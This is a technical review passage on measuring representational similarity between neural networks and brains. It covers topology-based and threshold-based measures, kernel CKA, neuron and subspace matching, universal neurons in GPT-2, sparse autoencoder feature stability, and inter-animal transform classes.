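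Even restricting the maps to orthogonal ones is a choice of invariance group, for the same reason as in the tests that delete principal components. After a ReLU, rescaling neurons without changing the network's function alters which directions are at right angles, so it can change the best accuracy under orthogonal maps.

### Representation Topology Divergence

Topology is a middle course, because claims about clusters, loops and holes allow bending but still exclude some representations. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023), in *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, mention a finding that the activity of grid cells, neurons involved in navigation, is shaped like the surface of a doughnut. That description fits many different geometries but excludes most sets of activity patterns.

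The activations on finitely many inputs, though, are only separate points. To find a shape, one has to decide how close two points must be to count as connected, which reintroduces distances.

Barannikov and colleagues introduced Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) in 2022. As Klabunde and colleagues describe it, RTD computes the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and divides them by their 90th percentile. It then links inputs whose distance is below a threshold and gradually raises the threshold, so that separate clusters merge. It compares the links in one network with the links that exist in either network, and adds up the ranges of thresholds over which a feature, such as a gap between two clusters, exists in one set of links but not the other.

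The three-input example shows the calculation if, for simplicity, we divide each network's distances by the largest one. In the original, the distances between inputs 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3 become 0.54, 0.69 and 1. In the copy with neuron 2 multiplied by ten, they become 0.51, 1 and 0.54. Clusters in the original merge at 0.54 and 0.69. If we link two inputs whenever they are close enough in either network, clusters merge at 0.51 and 0.54. The differences add up to 0.19. Starting from the copy instead gives 0, because its own clusters already merge at 0.51 and 0.54. RTD is therefore asymmetric, and in practice people combine the two directions.

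RTD is invariant to rotations, shifts and uniform scaling, as linear CKA is, but despite its name it is not invariant to continuous invertible maps in general. Between the two dot neurons, the same calculation gives 0.57 in both directions, even though an increasing function turns one into the other.

The evidence for RTD mostly concerns training. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) reports that Barannikov and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-20, and found that the RTD between a network's current and final activations fell during training. This is a weak test, since nearly any distance should shrink as a network approaches its final state. RTD between trained models also correlated well with how often their predictions disagreed, which is more informative, though the survey says this relationship needs more experiments.

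The score also depends on the number of inputs, since more inputs mean more clusters to merge and so more ranges to add up. The usual setting averages over ten random subsets of 500 inputs, and an RTD from subsets of 1,000 would not be comparable. *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity* (2026) points out that measures like RTD vary with sample size and have no upper limit, and proposes a symmetric version and a normalised similarity score to fix these problems.

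### Thresholds on distances

Lin and Kriegeskorte start from the table of distances between stimuli and flatten both ends of its range. They choose a lower threshold l and an upper threshold u and transform each distance d into

$$GT_{l,u}(d) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } d \le l \\ \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l < d < u \\ 1 & \text{if } d \ge u. \end{cases}$$

They treat differences in distance below l as noise. They argue that stimuli separated by more than u are already easy to distinguish, so moving them further apart adds little. In the first network's dogs and ships example, thresholds of 2 and 4 set the distances within each species to 0 and all the others to 1, and these values would stay the same if the ships were ten times further away.

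They replace the distances by their ranks before applying the thresholds, so the result is also unchanged by any distortion that keeps the order of the distances. Only the pattern of neighbours remains when l and u are close together, while the full ranking remains when l is 0 and u is the maximum.

A second version measures the shortest path between two stimuli through links shorter than u. Lin and Kriegeskorte illustrate it with 40 stimuli arranged in a figure of eight. If the two strands touch at the crossing, paths can take a shortcut there. A small gap between the strands removes the shortcut, which lengthens the paths between many pairs of stimuli but barely changes the straight-line distances.

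Lin and Kriegeskorte tested these measures on brain scans of 24 people who had viewed 62 images. They tried to identify each of eight visual regions in one person from the other people's data. The best thresholds were at the 40th and 65th percentiles of the distances, but many other settings did about as well. Measures near the topological end did not differ significantly from those near the geometric end (p = 0.43). Measures that kept only the closest neighbours did significantly worse than both.

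They repeated the test on ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier trained from different random seeds, identifying layers instead of regions. With little noise in the distances, the topological and geometric measures again performed similarly. With more noise, the geometric measures performed better.

So one can discard perhaps two thirds of the variation in distances and still identify a region or layer. The discarded variation may still be meaningful, because eight regions can differ so much that a rough description is enough to identify them. Lin and Kriegeskorte recommend topological measures mainly for hypotheses about topology, such as whether a region represents the orientations of a grating as a loop, and conclude that they should not generally replace geometric measures. Finding a loop would not show whether the region represents vertical and horizontal gratings more precisely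 than slanted ones.

Topological measures can also depend more on the choice of stimuli. Adding an image whose activations lie between those of two others can shorten the path between them, even though the activations of those two don't change.

### Kernels

Kernel methods are another way to allow nonlinear relationships. They replace the scalar product of two activation vectors with another similarity function. The most common one is the radial basis function (RBF),

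$$k(x_i, x_j) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where the width σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. CKA can use this table in place of the table of scalar products.

The RBF form is still invariant only to rotations, shifts and, if σ is a fixed fraction of the median distance, uniform scaling. Unlike the linear form, it counts all distances much larger than σ about the same. With σ equal to the median distance, the score between the two dot neurons is 0.65, slightly below the 0.68 of linear CKA. Kornblith and colleagues found that the two forms gave similar results in most of their experiments.

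As the width σ grows, the score approaches linear CKA. As σ shrinks towards zero, every input becomes similar only to itself, so the two tables become identical. The score then approaches 1 for any two representations that keep the inputs distinct.

Kernel CCA finds correlated nonlinear functions of the two sets of activations. With an RBF kernel and no penalty, the correlations are always perfect, because functions in this class can take any values on a finite set of distinct inputs. Penalizing the size of the functions makes the result informative again, but what counts as similar then depends on the penalty.

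A claim of sameness can also be empty under a narrower class of transformations. Suppose we allow only weighted sums of the activations, their squares and their pairwise products. A layer of 512 neurons has 131,840 such terms, more than the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, so the earlier result about linear maps with more neurons than inputs applies.

### Why some nonlinear freedom reduces to a linear one

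Researchers sometimes don't need a nonlinear measure because the networks' outputs already rule out curved differences between their representations. Suppose the dot neurons are the last layer before the output, and each network uses its neuron to classify images as "few" or "many". The logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is then a linear function of the neuron's activation, so it is linear in the number of dots in the first network and in the logarithm of that number in the second. Two such functions can agree on at most two of the four images unless both are constant. So the two networks cannot give the same probabilities for all four images unless they ignore the number of dots.

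The theorem of Roeder and colleagues extends this to wider last layers. If two models give identical outputs and the labels are sufficiently varied, their last-layer representations differ by at most an invertible linear map. An earlier layer could still use the logarithm, because later layers can undo it.

A measure that uses only the order of distances also seems to leave room for nonlinear distortions. Soares and colleagues propose one such measure, the share of input triplets (A, B, C) for which two networks agree on whether A is closer to B or to C. It is 2/3 between the three-input example and its copy with neuron 2 multiplied by ten. Moving one of 10,000 inputs arbitrarily far changes the measure by at most 0.0003 but can reduce linear CKA almost to zero.

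A theorem shows that, under suitable conditions and as the number of inputs grows without limit, the order of the distances between points determines a representation up to changes that preserve its shape, such as rotation and uniform scaling. So with enough inputs, two representations whose distances have the same order must have nearly the same shape.

The theorem applies only when the inputs fill a space of fixed dimension ever more densely, which need not happen in a very wide layer. Adding 100 to every squared distance in the three-input example changes the distances from 2.24, 2.83 and 4.12 to 10.2, 10.4 and 10.8. Their order stays the same, but the triangle becomes almost equilateral. A layer with at least n − 1 neurons can always produce such distances for n inputs, so a measure based only on order gives two quite different geometries a perfect similarity score.

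## Sameness of neurons, subspaces and features in claims of universality

The measures discussed so far give one score for a whole layer. Researchers who try to explain how networks work more often ask whether the parts of one network recur in others, because an explanation of one network carries over to others only if they do. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, trace the universality hypothesis, which holds that different networks develop analogous features, to a 2020 proposal by Olah and colleagues. Features are properties of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in an image or a comma in a text.

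Whether the evidence supports universality depends on what counts as a part. Suppose that a layer's activations are sums of features, so that

$$X = CV.$$

C has one row per input and one column per feature, and contains the strength of each feature in each input. Each row of V is the direction in activation space that the network uses for one feature. A claim that two networks "learn the same representation" can then mean any of the following:

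- Neurons: each neuron has a counterpart that responds to the same inputs. The columns of X and Y agree up to their order, and up to scale if we compare them by correlation. The group contains the permutations, with or without per-neuron scaling.
- Subspaces: the two layers, or parts of them, span the same patterns over the inputs, though no single neuron need have a counterpart. The group contains the invertible linear maps within the subspace, or only the rotations if the claim includes distances.
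- Features: the two networks have the same C, up to the order and positive scale of its columns, but each may have its own V. The group reorders and rescales features, not neurons.

### Matching neurons

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) began work on the neuron-level claim in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four AlexNet-style image classifiers from different starting weights, all about 58.7% accurate on ImageNet. They then correlated every unit in a layer of one network with every unit in the same layer of another, over the validation images. For convolutional layers, they treated each channel as a unit and each position in an image as a data point.

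Li and colleagues paired units in two ways, either giving each unit its best partner even if that partner was already paired with another unit, or finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The two methods agreed for most units. Where they disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the unit. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six units to span a subspace of human faces and another only five, which would leave the sixth unit without a partner although both networks represent the same subspace.

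In the first convolutional layer, 83% of units had a partner with a correlation above 0.5. In the next four layers, the shares were 63%, 37%, 8% and 25%. The threshold is lenient, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for only a quarter of the other's variance. Pairing units by mutual information, which captures nonlinear relationships that correlation can miss, gave much the same result.

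Gurnee and colleagues applied a stricter rule to GPT-2 language models trained from five random seeds. They recorded the activations of every feed-forward neuron on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in one model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other models. They then repeated the search after mixing the other model's neurons with a random matrix that acts approximately as a rotation. They counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation was more than 0.5 higher without the mixing than with it.

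This baseline removes any similarity that does not depend on the neuron axes. A neuron with a best correlation of 0.80 and a baseline of 0.35 fails the test, although it has a close counterpart. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family, and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled threshold exists, so these shares are not comparable with the 83% reported by Li and colleagues.

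The neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret. Some respond to a single letter, one to a comma in the previous position and another to medical text. They are usually silent and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that each detect one specific thing. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), which studied five GPT-2 models during training, found that more than 80% of universal neurons stayed universal at later checkpoints, and that switching them off significantly raised the loss.

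### The same features spread over different neurons

A low share of matched neurons is weak evidence that two networks encode different features. Suppose 16 features vary independently with equal variance. Network A has 16 neurons, each responding to one feature. In network B, each of the 16 neurons responds to all 16 features with weights of 0.25 or −0.25, with the signs arranged so that the neurons are uncorrelated. Both networks encode the same 16 features, and a rotation or reflection turns one layer into the other, so CCA and linear CKA are both 1. But every correlation between a neuron of A and a neuron of B is 0.25 or −0.25, so no neuron has a match under the rule of Li and colleagues.

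In general, a neuron that mixes k such features equally has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with a neuron that responds to just one of them, which falls below a threshold of 0.5 once k exceeds four. Gurnee and colleagues accept this point and treat their result as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit of analysis for most of what a network does, not that the models learned different things.

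### Matching subspaces

Li and colleagues also tested whether small groups of units correspond. They predicted each unit in one network from a weighted sum of units in another, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 when the prediction could use every unit. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units gave 0.392, compared with 0.372. They concluded that the networks share low-dimensional subspaces but span them with different basis vectors.

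The evidence for later layers is weak in either direction, because the unpenalised fit had probably not finished training. Its errors in the third, fourth and fifth layers were 0.43 to 0.48, barely better than the error of about 0.5 that the heaviest penalty gave in every layer. Those errors would suggest that the layers fail to match even linearly, which would be surprising. However, a light penalty lowered the error in the fourth layer from 0.478 to 0.423, and with this much data the unpenalised fit should have had the lowest error.

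Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, formally defined subspace matching. They represent each neuron as the vector of its activations over the inputs. A subset of neurons from one network matches a subset from another with tolerance ε if, for every neuron in either subset, some weighted sum of the other subset's neurons comes within ε times the neuron's length. To find the largest match, they start with all the neurons in both layers and repeatedly remove any neuron that the other layer's remaining neurons cannot reproduce within this tolerance. The score is the share of neurons left when no more need to be removed.

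Wang and colleagues trained five networks per setting, using VGG and ResNet architectures on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in deep networks. Layers near the input and the output sometimes scored higher, which they attribute to the shared images and shared labels. Even in those layers, they found very few matches between small groups of neurons.

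These results can be consistent with the high linear similarity that other studies report, because the matching rule is strict. With ε = 0.5, a neuron counts as matched only if the other network can reproduce at least 75% of the neuron's squared length. If the other network could reproduce 70% of every neuron's squared length, the layers would be closely related but the score would still be zero.

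The score compares subspaces, but it also depends on the neuron axes. Let u, v and w be uncorrelated response patterns of equal length. If network A has the neurons u and v, and network B has u and w, the neuron u matches in both and the score is 0.5. Now rotate A by 45 degrees, so that its neurons are (u + v)/1.41 and (u − v)/1.41. The layers still share one direction, and CCA stays at 0.5. But B can reproduce only half of the squared length of each of A's neurons, so at ε = 0.5 the score falls to 0. A match that does not cover both layers entirely is therefore a claim about groups of neurons, and its invariance group is closer to the permutations with scaling than to the invertible linear maps. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their networks differ or their measure is the wrong one.

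Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, compared principal components rather than individual neurons. They used cross-validated linear regression to predict each component of a layer from the activations of other networks, and called the average accuracy the component's universality. This score ranges from about 0 to 1, with no cut-off for counting a component as universal. They measured it in 20 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their starting weights, 19 networks with different architectures, and nine ResNet-50 networks trained on different tasks.

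In each set, most components scored near 0 and a small group scored near 1. These universal components were also the ones best predicted from brain scans of people viewing the same images. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal components had little effect on its overall similarity to the visual cortex.

The claims that most dimensions are idiosyncratic and that the networks are very similar can both be true of the same layers, because linear CKA gives weak directions very little weight. If two layers each have ten directions of variance 50 and ninety of variance 1, and share only the strong ones, they share 10% of their dimensions but have a linear CKA of 0.996. Counting dimensions also probably overstates how many are idiosyncratic, because a regression on limited data predicts weak components badly even when the other network contains them.

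Networks can share components without learning, just as the random networks described earlier had high CKA. Chen and Bonner found some universal components in untrained networks, but these resembled brain responses much less than the universal components of trained networks did.

### Matching features with learned dictionaries

Comparing features requires estimating C and V from the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This small network encodes each activation vector as a list of latents, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector by adding up one direction per active latent. The list is usually much longer than the layer is wide, and researchers treat each latent as an estimate of a feature.

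Sparsity singles out the feature directions. In network B above, when one feature is active with strength 1, all 16 neurons have activations of size 0.25, which add up to 4, whereas a description in terms of features needs only a single 1. If the features had normal distributions instead of being mostly zero, every rotated set of 16 directions would describe B equally well. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* adds that only rotations, reflections and shifts of the activations leave the reconstruction loss unchanged, so rescaling a neuron can change which dictionary the SAE learns.

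The simplest test trains two SAEs on the same layer of the same network and changes only the SAEs' starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with 32,768 latents on a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both SAEs describe the same activation space, so one can compare their directions by cosine. They paired the latents one-to-one to maximize the average cosine, once using the encoder weights, which detect a latent, and once using the decoder weights, which are the directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

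Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the share was 30% for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Among nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran the test on a larger scale, with 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Paulo and Belrose reported lower figures, but they used different models and larger dictionaries, and also required the encoders to agree.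 They found that adding latents lowers the shared fraction.

The type of SAE matters as much. The table compares three types on the same layer of GPT-2. ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of their latents, JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest latents.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Latents that recur in at least 95% of runs | Latents that recur in at most 5% |
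|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The network is the same in all three rows, so the share of matched features depends partly on the method used to find them. More training does not fully solve this problem. For TopK SAEs, the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

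### What a cosine of 0.7 accepts

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. In 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 small, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.15 with it. A cosine of 0.7 is therefore far above chance, but two directions 46 degrees apart can still represent different things.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes on the same layer, with between 768 and 98,304 latents for GPT-2 small. The paper calls a latent in the larger SAE novel if its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller one is below 0.7 for GPT-2 small or 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. The other latents in the larger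 SAE mostly covered the same information as the smaller SAE in a different way.

One of these ways is to combine features. To describe three shapes in three colours, a small SAE might learn six latents, one for each shape and one for each colour. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that each object activates one latent instead of two. Leask and colleagues found such combinations by training further SAEs on the directions of an SAE. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

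A matching threshold treats combinations of features inconsistently. If "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of equal length, their sum, "blue square", has a cosine of 0.71 with each and matches both at a threshold of 0.7. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it counts as novel at a threshold of 0.7 and as a match at 0.4, even though the smaller SAE already has all three directions.

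### Directions that vary within a shared subspace

Gerasimov and colleagues asked whether latents that fail to recur are noise or different descriptions of the same region of activation space. The second could happen when the directions of a group of features all lie in one plane. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild any vector in the plane using non-negative strengths, and so can the same three directions rotated within the plane by any angle. Different starting weights therefore lead to the same plane but different directions.

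They confirmed the mechanism with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 80 features with generic directions and 20 with directions in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. A direction placed at random in the plane would match a given feature equally often, because a cosine threshold of 0.7 covers 91 of the 360 degrees.

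For GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues took the unstable latents of one SAE, those that almost never recur, and found the subspace that best fits their directions. It fitted another SAE's unstable latents nearly as well as that SAE's own best subspace did. This supports their explanation of how unstable latents arise, but some of the fit would be expected anyway. The unstable latents effectively occupy about 60% of the dimensions of the activation space, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of an average direction's squared length. All these SAEs also reconstruct the same activations, so their directions have to cover much of the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

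Removing a given number of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The factor of four roughly compensates for the unstable latents being active less often. Automatic explanations more often described unstable latents as fragments of words and stable ones as phrases and grammatical roles.

A good explanation is not evidence that a latent will recur. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic explanations could still score highly, but few latents were stable.

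They also built a shared dictionary by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, and far fewer of its latents were unstable. However, it is shared between SAE training runs, not between networks.

### Dictionaries for two networks

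*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studies this question across different language models. The cosine between the directions of latents from two different models is meaningless, because the models' activation spaces have unrelated axes and often different widths. One can instead match latents by whether they are active on the same tokens, which compares the columns of C and ignores V.

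A crosscoder is a single dictionary trained on both networks. It computes one set of latents for each input and reconstructs each network's activations from them, using separate directions for each network. This fits the feature-level claim exactly, because the networks share C but not V. However, a latent can be specific to one network if its direction in the other is zero. The evidence for shared features is therefore the fraction of latents with substantial directions in both networks, not the quality of the reconstruction.

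That evidence has a weakness too. Suppose one network represents dogs and the other represents leashes, and dogs and leashes usually appear together. A single latent with a "dog" direction in one network and a "leash" direction in the other would look like a shared feature, because it needs one fewer active latent than two separate latents would, just as "blue square" does. Inputs that show a dog without a leash could reveal the mistake.

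### More features than neurons

A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. The feature directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so features interfere with each other, but this does little harm if only a few are active at a time.

With superposition, two networks can have identical features even though no linear map relates their activations. The two models with four labels and two neurons are an example. If we treat the labels as features, exactly one of which is active for each input, then C is the same in both models and every feature matches. But linear CKA is only 0.5, the same as CCA, and the best pairing of neurons has a correlation of 0.5.

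Similarity scores between layers that encode the same features can fall as the number of features grows. If two layers of p neurons encode the same m independent features of equal variance, each in its own random directions, the CCA score between them is about p/m. With 5,000 features and 500 neurons, the CCA score is about 0.1 and linear CKA is about 0.09.

Real networks usually match better than this. In the stitching tests of Godfrey and colleagues, joining networks with unrestricted linear maps nearly preserved their accuracy. This may be because a few strong features supply most of the variance, or because networks place related features in similar directions rather than at random. In either case, weaker features could still be arranged differently, which would lower linear scores even if the networks represented the same things.

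### Which inferences hold between levels

If X = CV and Y = XA for an invertible matrix A, then Y = C(VA), so Y has the same features as X with different directions. An exact match of neurons is a special case. Extra conditions are needed to infer an invertible linear map from shared features, or a match of neurons from an invertible linear map.

| Exact match between | Same neurons? | Same span? | Same features? |
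|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons, up to order and scale | yes | yes | yes |
| The spans of two whole layers | not in general | yes | yes |
| All features | not in general | only if the feature directions are linearly independent in both networks | yes |

Sharing features is therefore the weakest of the three claims, since it follows from either of the others. A poor linear match rules out a full match of neurons but not a match of features. The main exception to "not in general" in the second row is the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi, under which linear matches at two successive layers imply matching neurons if the networks use their neurons.

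Measured scores often come out in the opposite order. Paulo and Belrose compared two SAEs trained on the same network, so the neurons and the span were identical, but only 42% of the latents matched. That figure reflects a difference between the SAEs and is not evidence that networks learn different features. Similarly, finding that about 1% of the neurons in GPT-2 medium are universal does not mean that only about 1% of what the model learned is universal.

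If 100 neurons in a layer of one network have close counterparts in a layer of another, the two layers share a subspace of about 100 dimensions, provided the neurons are not near-copies of each other. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons in GPT-2 medium that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text, and these would add little more than one dimension. Two networks can also share a subspace with 95% of the variance without sharing 95% of their features, because a rare feature can lie entirely in the remaining 5%.

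A comparison of features between two networks needs a baseline from training the same kind of SAE more than once on one network and matching the latents by the same rule. If two SAEs trained on one network share 42% of their latents, 35% shared between two networks is close to the most the method could have detected.

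## Testing a transformation class on systems known to be alike

Researchers can choose an invariance group by taking systems that should count as the same, such as networks that differ only in their random seed or the same brain area in two animals, and finding the narrowest class of maps that relates them. The class must also distinguish things that should count as different, such as an early and a late layer. Training the same kind of sparse autoencoder twice on one network is a similar test, since it shows how much agreement the method can find when the network stays the same.

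### Matching layers across seeds

Kornblith and colleagues ran an early version of this test by matching layers between networks trained from different seeds. Linear CKA almost always found the corresponding layer, while CCA rarely did. But the two measures differ in both their invariance groups and how they weight directions, so the result doesn't show which difference matters.

Linear HSIC gives a cleaner comparison because it is the numerator of linear CKA up to a constant factor. It weights directions as CKA does but is not invariant to uniform scaling. It found the right layer only 22.2% of the time. A layer with large activations has a large HSIC with almost every other layer, so it often scores higher than the true counterpart. This is good evidence for using a measure that is invariant to uniform scaling when layers differ in scale.

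Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A measure that compared only the widths of two layers would pass perfectly in any architecture whose layers all have different widths. The score can also change while the invariance group stays the same. CKA with an RBF kernel found the right layer 80.6% of the time when the kernel's width was 0.2 times the median distance, and 99.1% when it was 0.4 times. In translation transformers every measure passed, so the test gave no basis for choosing between rotations and invertible linear maps.

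### Inter-animal transforms

In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) define the inter-animal transform class of a population as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between its members as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a proper subset of it, so one-to-one matching is stricter than linear maps. To compare a model with a brain, the researcher uses the same class and maps in both directions. The maps need not have inverses, so the class need not be a group.

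They began with an artificial population of AlexNet-style networks, based on a model of mouse visual cortex, that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Each unit applied a softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), followed by random noise similar to that in the firing of biological neurons. They fitted maps between networks on 8,000 images and tested them on another 2,000.

Ridge regression related these networks much better before each softplus than after it, the drop mentioned in the discussion of neuron-level matching. The networks came back together at the next layer's weighted sums, a pattern that Thobani and colleagues call zippering. Their zippering transform takes this into account in three steps:

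1. Apply the inverse of the softplus to one network's responses, which recovers its weighted sums.
2. Apply a fitted linear map to predict the other network's weighted sums.
3. Apply the softplus to the result.

Suppose a neuron receives the weighted sums −4, 0 and 4 for three inputs, and a neuron in another network receives 4, 0 and −4. After the softplus, the first neuron responds with 0.02, 0.69 and 4.02, and the second with the same values in reverse order. The best linear fit between their responses captures only 55% of the variance, but the zippering transform fits exactly.

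If the linear maps in step 2 are invertible, the zippering transforms form a group, because the softplus and its inverse cancel when we apply two transforms in a row. This group is the invertible linear maps applied to the representation before the softplus. The result is therefore as much about where to read the representation as about which maps to allow. The same construction would not work with a ReLU, which has no inverse.

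To see whether a wider class would do better, they trained a seven-layer network on a million response patterns to map between members of the population. It was not substantially more accurate than the zippering transform. They then measured how well each class separates layers with the silhouette score,

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where a is the mean dissimilarity between a layer and the same layer in other networks, and b is its mean dissimilarity to other layers. The zippering transform scored higher than ridge regression, soft matching and representational similarity analysis. The seven-layer network lost ground because it also related different layers to each other. Soft matching did badly because it related even the same layers poorly.

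Thobani and colleagues conclude that predicting responses well does not conflict with telling mechanisms apart. This conclusion follows partly from how the silhouette score is defined. When a, the dissimilarity within a layer, is smaller than b, the dissimilarity between layers, the score is 1 − a/b. Accurate prediction within a layer therefore raises the score even if the transformation class predicts other layers nearly as well. If dissimilarity is 1 − R², a class with an R² of 0.3 for the same layer and 0.1 for other layers scores 0.22. A class with 0.99 and 0.90 scores 0.90, although it relates almost any two layers.

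The ordering largely held in recordings from 31 mice, covering six brain areas and 118 visual stimuli. The activation function of real neurons is unknown, so the researchers replaced the inverse softplus with a transformation that makes responses more normally distributed, and the softplus with an exponential. Soft matching was again the least accurate, ridge regression was substantially better, and this approximate version of zippering was the most accurate.

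In brain scans of people who viewed 1,000 images, zippering was no better than ridge regression, perhaps because each scan unit averages over many neurons. Sparse regressions, which are stricter than ridge regression but looser than soft matching, reduced both accuracy and separation.

### How the class changes the ranking of models

Thobani and colleagues applied their method to a dispute about topographic networks, whose training adds a constraint on where units lie relative to each other. Linear regression from models to brains had not distinguished these networks from ordinary ones. One-to-one matching had favoured a topographic network with an intermediate constraint, but the matching predicted the brain poorly for every model.

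Ridge regression from model to brain again barely separated the models. Ridge regression from brain to model separated them strongly, much more than soft matching did, and favoured the topographic networks with intermediate constraints. Ridge regression in both directions also separated two convolutional networks and two transformer-based ones better than soft matching did.

Predicting the model from the brain helps to detect features that the brain lacks. A model with every feature of a brain area and a thousand unrelated ones predicts the area perfectly, but the area cannot predict the unrelated features. However, this reverse direction also gives higher scores to models that are easy to predict. The spatial constraint pushes neighbouring units towards similar responses, which probably leaves fewer directions of variation for a limited set of noisy scan units to predict. Thobani and colleagues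 leave the effect of sampling only some neurons to future work, and their noise correction does not cover noise in the predicting responses.

The mouse data give less support to any one class. Across four candidate models, stricter classes separated the models more when predicting the brain from the models, and looser classes separated them more when predicting the models from the brain. Averaged over both directions, the separation was about the same for every class. A workshop paper, *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, reports that an earlier relative of the zippering transform separated models of mouse vision better overall, but soft matching did better for some pairs.

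Researchers can also judge measures by behaviour instead of shared origin. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models and checked whether those with similar representations also made similar predictions, using new linear readouts rather than the networks' own later layers. Linear CKA and Procrustes distance agreed best with behaviour. Linear regression agreed only moderately, and on one task it did not noticeably separate trained from untrained models, so averaging both mapping directions, as this study did, does not guarantee that regression will tell models apart.

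### Circularity and its limits

Sagastuy Brena, Nayebi and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, expect animals of one species to have very similar neural responses, because researchers expect findings to generalise across animals. They then look for the transform that makes this similarity most evident. A class chosen this way can't later serve as evidence that the animals are alike. If two mice computed something differently, the method would favour a class wide enough to remove the difference, and that class would then hide the same difference between a mouse and a model.

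A comparative claim avoids most of this problem. For example, the claim that a model is as close to a mouse as mice are to each other is meaningful even if mice differ. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a standard of this kind, that a model's activations should be indistinguishable from a brain's within the natural variation between individuals. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, applies a version of this standard to patterns of alignment across brain regions. It builds a reference pattern for each person from the other people's data and checks whether models fall within the range that people show.

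The definition of the class also needs to be more precise. Under a literal reading, the smallest set of functions that relates 31 mice is the list of 930 fitted maps, one for each ordered pair, so the class should have to work for animals not used to choose it. There is also not always a single strictest class. For example, the linear maps and the zippering transforms do not contain each other, so neither class is stricter.

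A class fitted to one kind of system may not carry over to another. Sagastuy-Brena, Thobani and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling inter-animal variability*, used differences between networks as a stand-in for differences between animals, but networks trained from different seeds may not differ in the way brains do. The best class can also depend on the instrument, since zippering came out ahead on electrode recordings but not on brain scans. It can depend on the amount of data as well. A very flexible map would overfit 118 stimuli, so a more flexible class than the one that was most accurate might do better with more data.

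An external reference can avoid this circularity. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, used vowels, which phoneticians place on a plane according to two resonances of the vocal tract. Standard signal processing recovers these resonances from the recordings without using the networks under test, so the distances between vowels on the plane are a known answer. The study scored 27 representations of speech in 15 languages against these distances, using representational similarity analysis, linear CKA and Procrustes.

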